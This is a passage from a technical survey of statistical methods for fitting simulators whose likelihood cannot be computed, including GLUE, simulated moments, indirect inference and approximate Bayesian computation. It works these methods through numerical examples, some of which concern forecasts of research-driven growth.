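Hydrologists met the same problem when they fitted models of how rainfall becomes river flow. The British hydrologist Keith Beven popularized the term equifinality in that field for cases where many different parameter sets fit about equally well. *Parameter space exploration of ecological models* (2012) describes Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, or GLUE, which Beven and Andrew Binley proposed in 1992. The analyst draws many parameter sets from a prior, runs the simulator at each, scores every run for its closeness to the data, and discards runs that score below a threshold. The analyst keeps all the other runs and weights their forecasts in proportion to their scores.

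Statisticians object to GLUE's score because the analyst can choose almost any measure of fit, whereas a formal likelihood follows from an assumption about the noise. *Simulation Modeling* (2018) describes the score as an objective function that replaces the posterior but has no clear statistical interpretation. The choice of score can change the result considerably. In the one-parameter test case, the exact posterior has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. Suppose the analyst scores each θ as 1 − ((θ − 1)/k)², discards negative scores, and weights the prior by the rest. The result has mean 0.83 and variance 0.17 when k = 1, but mean 0.50 and variance 0.46 when k = 2, and GLUE has no rule for choosing k.

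A score based on the average error also does not narrow the range of plausible parameter values as data accumulate. After 100 independent observations that average 1, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05, but the GLUE distribution with a fixed k would stay about as wide as before. Beven defends this by arguing that formal likelihoods assume well-behaved random errors, whereas a river model is wrong in ways that persist, so a posterior that narrows quickly is falsely precise. This criticism is fair when the simulator is misspecified, but GLUE replaces one questionable assumption with a threshold that is even harder to test, so its intervals have no guaranteed chance of containing the truth. Keeping every parameter set that fits is still worthwhile, but without the arbitrary score.

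### Diagnosing the problem

The most common diagnostic is the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter, adjusts all the others to get the best fit, and records the log-likelihood. Repeating this over a grid of values gives a curve. By the usual large-sample rule, the 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak. The one-parameter test case has no other parameters to adjust, so the curve is −2(1 − θ)² and the interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98.

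On the steady path of the research law, the profile for λ is flat, because any positive λ fits the data exactly when β = 0.8λ. The profile for r has a clear peak at 1.25. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function* treats a profile that is flat throughout as a sign of structural unidentifiability, and one that is flat on only one side as practical unidentifiability, which more data might resolve. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes that no sharp line separates a shallow profile from an adequate one, so the analyst must choose a threshold. In the American productivity data, the log-likelihood at λ = 0 is only about 1.1 below the peak, so zero lies inside the 95% interval. For Stockfish, it is about 4 below the peak.

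*Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* (2019) notes that a profile for one parameter does not show which others compensate for it. Recording the refitted values of the other parameters at each grid point takes little extra work and, here, shows β rising steadily with λ.

A simulator with an intractable likelihood needs a substitute. Warne, Maclaren and colleagues (2023), in *Generalised likelihood profiles for models with intractable likelihoods*, replace the likelihood with exp(−δ·loss), where the loss measures the mismatch between model and data and δ sets how sharply the curve falls. They choose δ by simulation:

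1. Find the parameter values with the smallest loss.
2. Generate many artificial data sets at those values.
3. Compute the profile for each artificial data set.
4. Choose the δ for which the 95% intervals contain the known values about 95% of the time.

Changing δ only raises each curve to a different power, so step 3 has to be done only once. In examples from ecology and biology, the resulting intervals had coverage closer to the stated level than standard bootstrap intervals did. The method needs a loss that the analyst can calculate directly for any θ, which not every simulator allows.

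Artificial data can also be used to test parameter recovery. The analyst picks known parameter values, simulates a history as short and noisy as the real one, and fits it with the same statistics and the same algorithm. If the fit cannot recover the known values from the simulator's own data, it will not find the right values in real data. The analyst should repeat the test at several parameter settings, because a parameter may be identifiable in one region and not in another. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) compared a detailed model of tumour growth with two simpler models, using artificial data from the detailed model. The profiles of both simpler models had well-defined intervals.

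### When the forecast is affected

An undetermined parameter does no harm if the forecast depends only on combinations that the data do determine. If research input keeps growing at 0.4 a year, the forecast is that A keeps growing at 0.5 for every pair in the table. If input growth falls to 0.2, A's growth eventually falls to 0.25 for every pair. Ten years after the change, it is between 0.27 and 0.36 depending on the pair, which is a narrow enough range for a planner to use.

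Brown and colleagues fitted a 48-parameter model of signalling inside cells to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the fitted model gave a tight prediction of how a particular protein would respond when a drug blocked one branch of the network. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that, to get a similarly useful prediction from direct measurements, an experimenter would have had to measure all 24 relevant parameters to within 25%. With 23 of them measured and the last known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction became useless.

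The fit worked because the experiments had already varied the parameter combinations on which the prediction depended. The steady history, however, contains nothing like a tenfold rise in research input from AI. The effect of that jump depends on λ itself, which the history does not determine, so a combination that was sloppy (it barely affected the fit to past data) becomes stiff (it strongly affects the forecast). If computing power and research labour have also grown together, it will be similarly hard to tell from the data how easily one could replace the other. Bouchaud also expects agent-based forecasts to become more sensitive to their parameters as the horizon lengthens.

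The direct way to test whether sloppiness affects a forecast is to run the forecast from many parameter sets that fit the data about equally well. If the forecasts agree, the sloppiness is harmless for that forecast. The test covers only uncertainty about parameters, since every run uses the same simulator structure.

### Remedies

The analyst can combine λ and β into the single parameter r, which the data determine. Bouchaud describes a more general version, in which the modeller follows a sloppy direction until some parameters reach zero or infinity and then removes them. The simpler model suits the conditions in which the data arose, but it can be badly wrong outside them. For example, following the research law's sloppy direction to λ = β = 0 leaves a model in which A grows at 0.5 a year regardless of research spending. This model fits the steady history perfectly but cannot produce an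 explosion.

One option is to fix some parameters. Erdil and colleagues report that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in a study of research productivity, set λ to 1 and obtained β of about 3.1 for the American economy. That is reasonable for estimating r, but in the example above, setting λ to 1 would produce a confident forecast of one year, and all of the confidence would come from the assumption. Any independent evidence about λ is better expressed as a prior with a realistic width. In a model with a single sloppy direction, one good measurement is enough, because β follows from r once λ is known.

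New data help most when they come from periods or fields in which research input changed sharply, as with Stockfish. More years of the same steady growth add little. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that new experiments chosen to pin down sloppy parameters can make omitted mechanisms matter, so that the model no longer fits. A wartime research programme, for example, would supply a sudden jump in input, but its urgency and narrow goal might affect its progress as much as its size, and the research law has no term for either.

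Where none of this settles the matter, the analyst can report every forecast that is consistent with the data. *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models* (2011) does this by profiling the prediction instead of a parameter. For each possible value of the forecast, the analyst finds the best fit that produces it and keeps the value if that fit is good enough. In the steady example, every positive explosion time passes, so the data alone set no limits. A prior narrows the range, but the forecast then depends on which prior is chosen. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 1, the median time to explosion is 3.8 years. If the logarithm of λ is uniform over the same range, the median is 6.3 years. No amount of steady history could show which prior was better.

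## Simulated moments and indirect inference

The most direct way to fit a simulator with an intractable likelihood is to search for the parameter values that bring its summary statistics closest to the observed ones. Economists formalized this idea around 1990. Lars Hansen's generalized method of moments (1982) already estimated parameters by matching averages, but it required a formula for the model's predicted averages. In 1989 Daniel McFadden, and separately Ariel Pakes and David Pollard, showed that averages over simulated data could replace the formula. Bong-Soo Lee and Beth Ingram (1991) and Darrell Duffie and Kenneth Singleton (1993) worked out the theory for time series. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) credits the four papers from 1989 to 1993 with the method and describes it as especially useful for models of governments that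 default on their debts, where the likelihood is unavailable or takes too much computation.

### The distance to be minimised

Strictly, a moment is the average of some function of the data, such as average growth or average squared growth. Economists use the word more loosely for any statistic they match, including correlations. The analyst lists the observed moments in a vector, m_data. For a given θ, the analyst runs the simulator S times, computes the same moments from each artificial history, and averages them to get m_sim(θ). The simulated method of moments chooses the θ that minimises

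Q(θ) = (m_data − m_sim(θ))′ W (m_data − m_sim(θ))

W is a square matrix of weights. If W is diagonal, Q is a weighted sum of squared gaps between the data and the simulations.

There must be at least as many moments as parameters, just as a system of equations needs at least as many equations as unknowns. For example, average growth alone cannot determine both the drift of a random walk and the size of its shocks. With exactly as many moments as parameters, some θ will usually bring Q to zero, and the choice of W makes no difference. With more moments than parameters, usually no θ matches them all, so W determines how closely the fit matches each one.

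Having at least as many moments as parameters does not guarantee that the moments determine the parameters. On a steady growth path, for example, the growth rates from ten separate decades would still not determine λ and β in the research law.

### Simulation noise

Suppose the simulator is right and the true parameter value is θ₀. The observed moment differs from its expected value by a random error with variance V, because history happened only once. The average of S simulated moments at θ₀ has an independent error with variance V/S. The gap between the two therefore has variance

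V + V/S = V(1 + 1/S)

The estimate of θ shifts roughly in proportion to this gap, so simulation multiplies the estimate's variance by 1 + 1/S. Shalizi's *A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features* (2021) gives the same factor for indirect inference.

In the one-parameter test case, the moment is x itself. The average of S simulations is θ plus the average of S noise draws, and the estimate is the θ that makes this average equal the observed value of 1. Its variance is 0.25 × (1 + 1/S), which is 0.50 for S = 1 and 0.275 for S = 10. More simulations bring the variance closer to 0.25, but it stays above the exact posterior variance of 0.2 because the method does not use the prior. For the same reason, the estimate centres on 1 instead of the posterior mean of 0.8.

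Ten simulations are therefore nearly as good as a thousand, but if one run lasts an hour, trying 200 values of θ with S = 10 still takes 83 days on one machine.

The analyst should reuse the same random draws at every θ. In the test case, the simulated moment then rises smoothly, one for one with θ. With fresh draws each time and S = 10, it would vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the search would tend to stop wherever the noise happened to bring the simulated moment close to the observed one.

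The usual formulas for standard errors assume that each statistic approaches a fixed value as the series gets longer, which is doubtful for a single accelerating history. As an alternative that needs no formula, Shalizi mentions simulating many data sets with the estimated parameters, refitting the simulator to each, and using the spread of the new estimates to measure the uncertainty.

### Weighting the moments

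The simplest choice is to give every moment the same weight, but the result depends on the units. If one moment is average growth and another is a correlation, writing growth as 2 (per cent) instead of 0.02 makes its squared gap 10,000 times as large. Equal weights also treat a noisy moment as if it were as reliable as a precise one.

If the simulator is right, the weights that give the parameter estimates the smallest variance are the inverse of the covariance matrix of the moments. With these weights, Q measures each gap in standard errors and accounts for correlations between moments. Shalizi describes the usual way to find them, which is to fit the simulator with crude weights, simulate many histories at that estimate to measure the covariance matrix, and refit with its inverse.

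The optimal weights become unreliable when there are many moments. Ten moments have a covariance matrix with 55 separate entries, which is a lot to estimate from 70 annual observations. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, tested this on an artificial problem with one unknown parameter and 200 observations, using the averages of x, x², x³ and so on as moments. Although each added moment in principle contained some extra information about the parameter, the standard error with eleven moments and weights estimated from the data was eight times that of maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable.

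### Indirect inference

Anthony Smith (1993) and Christian Gouriéroux, Alain Monfort and Eric Renault (1993) proposed a related method, indirect inference. It replaces the list of moments with the estimated parameters of a second, simpler model, called the auxiliary model. This model must be easy to fit but need not describe the data accurately. For time series, a common choice is an autoregression, which predicts each value from earlier ones.

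1. Fit the auxiliary model to the real data and record its estimated parameters.
2. Choose a value of θ, simulate S histories as long as the real one, and fit the auxiliary model to each.
3. Average the simulated estimates and measure their distance from the real ones, using a weighting matrix as before.
4. Change θ and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distance is as small as possible.

An example with measurement error shows why a wrong auxiliary model can still give the right answer. Suppose again that true growth varies independently from year to year with variance 4, and that the recorded log level has an independent error each year, also with variance 4. The simulator includes both the growth variation and the measurement error, but the analyst knows neither the growth variance u nor the error variance e. The auxiliary model regresses each year's recorded growth on the previous year's.

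This regression is wrong about the economy, because the recording errors alone make slow growth seem to follow fast growth. But they create the same false pattern in the simulated data. With a long series, the regression's slope and the variance of recorded growth settle at

slope = −e/(u + 2e)
variance = u + 2e

The *binding function* maps θ to the values that the auxiliary estimates converge to. In the real data the slope is −1/3 and the variance is 12, so e = 12/3 = 4 and u = 12 − 8 = 4, which are the true values.

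The method requires the binding function to be one-to-one, so that different values of θ lead to different auxiliary estimates. If the auxiliary model recorded only the variance, then u = 4 with e = 4, u = 10 with e = 1, and u = 12 with e = 0 would all give a variance of 12, and the fit could not distinguish between them.

Even with a one-to-one function, the estimate can be imprecise. With 70 years of data, the slope has a standard error of about 0.1. Moving the slope by one standard error in either direction, with the variance held at 12, gives an implied standard deviation of true growth that ranges from about 1.3 to 2.5 points. *Approximate Maximum Likelihood for Complex Structural Models* (2020) explains that matching real and simulated statistics removes the bias of a wrong auxiliary model, but the precision of indirect inference depends on how efficiently the auxiliary model's parameters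 can be estimated. An auxiliary model that describes the data well therefore usually gives a better estimate of θ.

Step 2 is slow if the auxiliary model is slow to fit. *Indirect Inference with a Non-Smooth Criterion Function* (2017) describes a version that avoids refitting. It takes the auxiliary estimates from the real data and chooses the θ at which they come closest to being the best fit to the simulated data.

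### Choosing moments and measuring their influence

According to Platt (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models Using Neural Networks*, simulated moments became the most widespread distance-minimising method for fitting agent-based economic models. Platt sees a critical weakness in the method because the choice of moments is arbitrary and the quality of the estimates depends on it.

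Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed a way to make that dependence visible in 2017. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the simulated moments with respect to the parameters, which the analyst can approximate by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulator. The sensitivity matrix is

Λ = (G′WG)⁻¹G′W

Each entry gives the change in one estimated parameter when one observed moment rises by one unit. The entries become very large if G′WG has a sloppy direction, meaning an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is near zero.

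The matrix helps a reader who suspects that something outside the simulator influenced a particular moment. Suppose an analyst estimates the research law's λ from a sudden jump in research input. The only moment is the log of the ratio of technology's growth rate just after the jump to its rate just before, which the law predicts will equal λ times the log of the factor by which input rose. The sensitivity of the estimate to this moment is therefore 1/log 2 ≈ 1.4 if input doubled, but 1/log 1.1 ≈ 10.5 if it rose by 10%. If a lucky discovery raised the growth rate by 5% at the same time, the estimate of λ would be 0.07 too high in the first case and 0.51 too high in the second.

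Papers that use simulated moments could report this matrix next to the estimates with little extra work. But it covers only small changes and can't show how a moment that the analyst left out would affect the estimates.

### The test of overidentifying restrictions

When there are more moments than parameters, the gap between simulated and observed moments that remains at the best fit can be used to test the simulator. With the optimal weights, including the factor 1 + 1/S, the minimum of Q is Hansen's J-statistic. If the simulator is right and the sample is large, J follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of moments minus the number of parameters. A J far in the upper tail of that distribution is evidence against the simulator.

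Suppose growth averaged 1% a year over 25 years and 3% over the next 25, and the simulator is a random walk with constant drift and annual shocks of 3 points. The moments are average growth in each half, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. The best estimate of the drift is 2%, which misses each moment by 1 point, or 1.67 standard errors, so J = 2 × 1.67² = 5.6. Two moments and one parameter leave one degree of freedom, so J would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the drift were constant, and the test rejects the simulator. With only one simulation per parameter value, J would typically have been about 2.8, too low to reject.

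Adding an acceleration parameter would bring J to zero, but only because the model would then have two parameters for two moments, leaving nothing to test.

The J statistic is useful even to an analyst who already accepts that the simulator is only approximately right. In the example, changing the weights can give any drift estimate between 1% and 3%. Equal weights give 2% with a standard error of 0.42 points, and using only one half of the data gives 1% or 3% with a standard error of 0.6 points. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, prove a general version of this for simulators whose errors are about as large as the sampling noise. The estimates an analyst can reach at a given standard error form an interval around the optimally weighted estimate, with a width proportional to √J. They also show that, for any hypothesis about the parameter, some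 choice of weights produces a t-statistic of at least √J. Once J passes 3.84, an unscrupulous analyst could therefore reject any value at the 5% level.

Few economists report the J statistic. Andrews and colleagues examined 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that used the generalized method of moments or something similar. Of these, 22 had more moments than parameters, and 14 of the 22 reported no results with the optimal weights. Only three papers reported J or a test based on it, while 25 compared the model's moments with the data informally, for example in a chart. Andrews and colleagues consider other weights reasonable when the model is wrong, but point out that changing the weights then changes the quantity being estimated. In the example, putting all the weight on the second half estimates recent drift. A forecaster may well prefer that, but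 should say so and explain why.

An analyst can also leave some moments out of the estimation and then check whether the fitted simulator reproduces them, which economists call testing "non-targeted" moments. A formal test requires the correlations between the moments, which are often unavailable when the moments come from different published studies. *Standard Errors for Calibrated Parameters* (2021) searches over all the covariance matrices that the known standard errors allow and uses the one that gives the smallest test statistic. A rejection then holds whatever the true correlations are, but the test is less likely to detect a bad simulator.

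### Finding the minimum

Because a simulator gives no formula for Q, the analyst has to search for its minimum, and Q is often rough. In a simulator of yes-or-no choices, a tiny change in θ usually changes no decisions and occasionally flips one, so Q is a series of flat steps on which a method that follows the slope cannot move. Kaji and colleagues found such jumps in a simple choice model, and slightly smoothing the simulated choices removed them and hardly affected the estimate. In an agent-based model the jumps can be large, because one household losing a job a month earlier may change what its neighbours do for years.

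Q can also have several minima. The simulated ball can land 13 metres away after either a low throw or a high one, so a search that starts from a low angle will find the low throw and stop. The usual precaution is to start from many points and to combine a method that explores at random with one that refines the best candidates.

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, fitted 36 parameters of a well-known model of the American economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters (2007). They used likelihood, not moments, but the search problem is the same, and they report that the likelihood has many flat sections and local minima. They ran two search methods from five random starting points each, with 50,000 evaluations per starting point, or half a million in total. On their data, which run to 2018, the parameters they found fitted considerably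 better than the published ones, and some of the values were very different.

### Identification in general equilibrium models

Standard errors and J-statistics have been examined most thoroughly in dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, such as the Smets–Wouters model, and identification has also caused the most trouble in these models. Fabio Canova and Luca Sala (2009) concluded that "observational equivalence, partial and weak identification problems are widespread", as quoted in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026). Observational equivalence means that two sets of parameter values predict exactly the same data. Under partial identification, the data determine only some combination of the parameters, as with r in the research law on a steady path. Under weak identification, Q has a single minimum but is almost flat around it.

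A small example, based on an argument that the economist John Cochrane made in 2011, shows how observational equivalence arises. Measure the interest rate i and inflation π as deviations from their normal levels. Investors require an interest rate that covers expected inflation, and the central bank raises the rate when inflation rises:

iₜ = expected πₜ₊₁
iₜ = φπₜ + vₜ

Here φ is the strength of the bank's response, and v is a disturbance to its policy, a fraction ρ of which carries over to the next period. If φ is above 1, the only solution in which inflation stays bounded is

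πₜ = −vₜ/(φ − ρ), with iₜ = ρπₜ

Regressing the interest rate on inflation therefore gives ρ, not φ. With ρ = 0.5, a bank with φ = 1.5 and disturbances of standard deviation 1 produces the same inflation and interest rates as a bank with φ = 2.5 and disturbances of standard deviation 2. An analyst could match fifty moments of these two series and still learn nothing about φ, which is needed to forecast what happens when the bank changes its rule.

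Identification problems vary in severity among larger models. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* reports that Ivana Komunjer and Serena Ng (2011) found that one of the three parameters of a policy rule needed a further restriction. Nikolay Iskrev (2010) found that the Smets–Wouters model passes a mathematical test of whether small changes in its parameters alter its predictions, once the analyst fixes two of them. *Estimating a Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (2019) uses a model with nine parameters, but the data determine only six quantities, so the analyst has to fix three parameters in advance. *On the Identification of Diagnostic Expectations* (2025) found no observational equivalence in a recent model, but reports that identification remains difficult in small samples.

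McDonald and Shalizi asked how much data the Smets–Wouters model would need. They simulated economies from the model at known parameter values and refitted it to between 25 and 275 years of the simulated data, repeating this 100 times. They started every search at the true values to make the task easier. Many parameter estimates settled at the wrong values or did not settle at all, and the average parameter error stopped improving long before 275 years. Forecast errors also levelled off after about a century of data, slightly above the errors from forecasting with the true parameters.

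They then gave the model its seven data series in the wrong order, for example with hours worked in place of inflation. Of the 5,039 wrong orderings, about 38% forecast the last 51 quarters better than the correct one on their main measure. This is strong evidence against reading the fitted parameters as facts about the economy, although the test period included the unusual 2008–2009 recession. The correct ordering fit the earlier 200 quarters best, but that measure of fit included the priors, which economists had written with the correct ordering in mind.

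### Neural versions

Neural networks can remove the need to choose moments by hand. Kaji and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real observations from simulated ones, and choose the θ at which it is least accurate. When the classifier is a logistic regression, the method is equivalent in large samples to simulated moments with the optimal weights, and the regression's inputs act as the moments. With the best possible classifier and plentiful simulations, the method is as precise as maximum likelihood. A flexible enough neural network comes close to this precision without requiring a likelihood.

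The adversarial method also loses less precision when given too many moments. In the test where eleven moments made the standard error of simulated moments eight times that of maximum likelihood, the adversarial method's standard error was three times that of maximum likelihood. With seven moments, its standard error was about the same as maximum likelihood's. Kaji and colleagues applied the method to the saving decisions of elderly Americans and found that the wish to leave a bequest was an important motive at all levels of wealth. Their theory assumes many independent observations, such as households, whereas a single history of the world economy provides far fewer, and those observations depend on one another.

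Wei and Jiang (2025), in *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, replace the search over θ with a neural network. They draw many values of θ, simulate a data set from each, and train the network to predict θ from the data set's moments. Given the moments of the real data, the network returns an estimate of θ and a measure of the estimate's accuracy. With enough training data, these approach the posterior mean and variance given the moments, so in the one-parameter test case, with training values drawn from the prior, they would approach 0.8 and 0.2. The network can learn to ignore a moment that contains no information about θ, whereas the optimal weighting matrix accounts only for the moments' variances and covariances. In Wei and Jiang's test on a simple time series, adding redundant moments raised the error of the method of moments substantially and the network's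 error much less.

Wei and Jiang expect little benefit when most of the computing goes into solving the model rather than simulating it repeatedly. Many economic models are of this kind, because the program must work out what households will do in every situation before it can simulate any of them. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* trains a network to approximate the solution, with the parameters as additional inputs, so the analyst need not solve the model again at each θ. Any error in the network's solution then affects every simulated moment, and a larger S does not average it away.

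## Approximate Bayesian computation

Simulated moments yields one best value of θ, whereas approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) yields a sample of values from an approximate posterior. According to Sunnåker, Busetto and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, the statistician Donald Rubin described the scheme in 1984 as a thought experiment about what a posterior means. Population geneticists put it into practice in the late 1990s, when Simon Tavaré and colleagues wanted to estimate how long ago the common ancestor of a sample of DNA sequences lived. The hidden state was the family tree linking the sequences, and the likelihood had to account for every possible tree. They simulated trees instead, and accepted or rejected each run by comparing the number of DNA sites that varied within the simulated sample with the number in the real one. Beaumont, Zhang and Balding (2002)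 named the method in *Approximate Bayesian computation in population genetics*.

### The rejection algorithm

The basic version has five steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at that θ and compute the summary statistics of the simulated history.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated and the observed statistics, usually after dividing each statistic by its typical spread so that the units do not matter.
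4. Keep θ if the distance is no more than a tolerance h, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until there are enough kept values, often a thousand or more.

The prior determines how often the algorithm tries each θ, and the simulator determines how often a trial at that θ succeeds. The kept values therefore occur in proportion to the prior times the probability of a match, which is Bayes' rule with that probability in place of the likelihood. If h is zero, only exact matches are kept, and the kept values are draws from the posterior given the statistics. If h is very large, every draw passes, and the kept values are draws from the prior.

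Most analysts set h indirectly, by running the simulator a fixed number of times and keeping the closest runs, typically 1% or 0.1% of them according to *Regression approaches for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2017).

### Two separate errors

The tolerance h causes an error that shrinks as h falls. The summary statistics cause a second error, which remains even when h is zero, because the algorithm can at best return the posterior given the statistics rather than the full data.

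Sunnåker and colleagues illustrate both with a system that switches between two states, A and B, and an instrument that sometimes records the wrong state. The unknown parameter is the probability of a switch at each step. The data are 20 readings, and the statistic is the number of changes from one reading to the next, which is six. They draw five values of the parameter from a uniform prior and keep those whose simulated sequences have between four and eight changes. Of the five draws (0.08, 0.43, 0.53, 0.68 and 0.87), they keep only the first two. A real application would use far more draws, but even at zero tolerance the result would still differ considerably from the exact posterior, because the statistic does not separate misreadings from real switches. A single B in a long run of A's is probably a misreading, but it adds two changes to the count, just as two real switches would.

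Poorly chosen summary statistics are even more harmful when the analyst uses ABC to compare simulators. For each run, the analyst picks a simulator at random and then draws its parameters. Each simulator's share of the kept runs is taken as its posterior probability. Suppose the candidates are the random walk with constant drift and the version with acceleration, with equal prior probabilities and the same prior for the average drift. If the only statistic is total growth, runs from the two simulators are kept equally often, because acceleration does not affect it, and the analyst would report 50% for each whatever the data showed.

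### What the tolerance assumes

Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, showed that the tolerance is equivalent to an assumption about error. Replace the yes-or-no rule in step 4 with a kernel K, so that a run with output x passes with a probability proportional to K(x_obs − x). The kept values then have the density

p(θ) · ∫ K(x_obs − x) p(x|θ) dx

up to a constant. The integral is the likelihood of a simulator whose output includes an extra random error with distribution K. ABC therefore gives the exact posterior for a noisier simulator than the one the analyst wrote. The ordinary cutoff corresponds to an error that is equally likely to take any value up to h and can never exceed it, which Wilkinson considers a poor description of most measurement errors.

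In the one-parameter test case, a normal kernel with standard deviation 0.5 adds a variance of 0.25 to the simulator's own noise variance of 0.25. The total variance is 0.5, so the observation has a precision of 1/0.5 = 2, against 1 for the prior. The posterior variance is then 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 and the mean is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 without the kernel. The table shows how the posterior and the share of runs kept change with the width of the kernel.

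| Standard deviation of kernel | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Share of runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 0 (exact posterior) | 0.80 | 0.20 | none |

The result also gives a way to avoid the error entirely. If the noise in the test case is measurement error, the analyst can delete it from the program, so that the simulator returns θ, and use the noise distribution as the kernel. The kept values then follow the exact posterior, and 30% of runs pass, ten times as many as with the narrowest kernel in the table. Wilkinson applies the same idea to dating the origin of the primates, where the hidden state is a tree of species, each with some chance of leaving a fossil. The simulator produces only the tree, and a formula gives the probability of the observed fossil counts. A growth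 simulator could produce true economic output, and the kernel would represent the errors in the national accounts. The gain shrinks as the number of data points grows, because the probability of any particular record becomes tiny and few runs pass.

### The cost of more statistics

With ten summary statistics, halving the tolerance cuts the share of runs kept about a thousandfold, so tightening it soon becomes impractical. Suppose an analyst does a million one-second runs and keeps 1,000 parameter values. On 1,000 processors, this takes 17 minutes. Keeping 1,000 values at half the tolerance takes about a billion runs, or almost 12 days.

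With ten statistics, about half of the kept runs also have a distance greater than 0.93h, because most of the volume of a ten-dimensional ball lies near its surface. *Regression approaches for Approximate Bayesian Computation* says that theory of this kind often predicts worse results than are seen in practice, partly because it ignores correlations between statistics. Ten strongly correlated statistics behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

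### Regression adjustment

Beaumont and colleagues proposed correcting the kept values for the mismatch that remains. The analyst regresses the kept parameter values on their simulated statistics, which gives a fitted formula m(s) for the average θ at each value of the statistics. Each kept value then moves by the difference between the prediction for the observed statistics and the prediction for its own:

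θ_adjusted = θ + m(s_obs) − m(s)

In the test case, the average θ among runs with output x is 0.8x. A kept run with θ = 0.3 and x = 0.6 has an output 0.4 below the observation, so the adjustment raises its θ by 0.8 × 0.4, to 0.62. Adjusting all the runs kept with the wide kernel of standard deviation 0.5 changes their mean from 0.67 to 0.8 and their variance from 0.33 to 0.2. These are the exact posterior values, obtained with no extra runs.

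The correction is exact here because the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere. Elsewhere it is approximate and can change the conclusion. *Regression approaches for Approximate Bayesian Computation* estimates what share of a hybrid butterfly species' ancestry came from one of its two parent species, using a million simulations, 16 statistics and the closest 0.5% of runs. Without adjustment the estimate is 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.88, so the data seem to provide little information. A linear adjustment gives 0.93 (0.86 to 0.98), and replacing the straight line with a neural network gives 0.84 (0.69 to 0.93). In tests on simulated data with known answers, the linear adjustment reduced the error, which is good evidence that the unadjusted estimate was the worst of the three. But the linear adjustment's interval is too narrow to include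 the neural network's estimate.

If a parameter must be positive, the analyst should apply the regression adjustment to its logarithm, because adjusting the parameter directly could take it below zero. It also helps to check that the observed statistics lie among the simulated ones, since the regression is otherwise extrapolating. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) warns that adjusted estimates can behave erratically when the simulator is wrong.

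### Proposing better values

Rejection also wastes runs on parameter values that the data rule out. If the prior in the test case had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the narrowest kernel would keep 0.5% of runs instead of 3%. If the analyst could draw θ from the exact posterior, the same kernel would keep 7%.

*Adaptive approximate Bayesian computation* (2008) describes a Markov chain version that Paul Marjoram and colleagues introduced in 2003. The chain proposes a value near the current one and runs the simulator there. If the output matches the data, the chain moves with a probability that depends on the prior and the proposal rule. Otherwise it stays where it is. The chain spends most of its time in promising regions, but if it reaches a value where matches are rare, it can get stuck there for thousands of runs.

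Sequential versions use a whole population of values, which makes them harder to trap and easy to spread over many processors. Li, Barahona and Thomas (2026), in *Simulation-free approximate Bayesian computation for stochastic reaction networks*, describe the standard scheme as a series of weighted populations with shrinking tolerances:

1. Run the rejection algorithm with a loose tolerance until it has kept, say, 1,000 values.
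2. Pick one of the kept values at random, according to its weight, and shift it by a small random amount.
3. Run the simulator at the new value and keep it if it passes a tighter tolerance. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 new values.
4. Give each new value a weight equal to its prior density divided by the density with which step 2 proposes it.
5. Return to step 2 with a still tighter tolerance.

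The weights correct the bias from proposing parameter values where earlier rounds succeeded. Without them, each round would count the data again and the posterior would be too narrow.

Better proposals for θ do not remove the difficulty of matching many statistics, because a stochastic simulator rarely reproduces ten noisy statistics closely even at the true θ.

### Use in epidemic forecasting

*Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026) uses plain rejection. Its simulators divide New York City's population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and compute weekly cases over 27 weeks. For each fit, the researchers drew 500,000 parameter sets and kept the closest 2,500 (0.5%). This is practical only because such simple simulators run very quickly.

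These simulators contain no random draws, so the spread of the kept values depends heavily on the 0.5% rule. Keeping 0.1% would give narrower intervals from the same data, and a small enough fraction would leave only the best-fitting values. Unless the analyst chooses the tolerance to represent the real error in the case counts, the intervals depend on an arbitrary threshold, as they do in GLUE. Averaging several random runs before comparing them with the data causes a similar problem, because it removes much of the variation that a single real history contains. *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* (2024) reports that an earlier team did this with CityCOVID, an agent-based model of Chicago, using a sequential version of ABC. The averages matched the data well enough to support the city's and the state's public health planning, but that is little evidence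 that the intervals were the right width.

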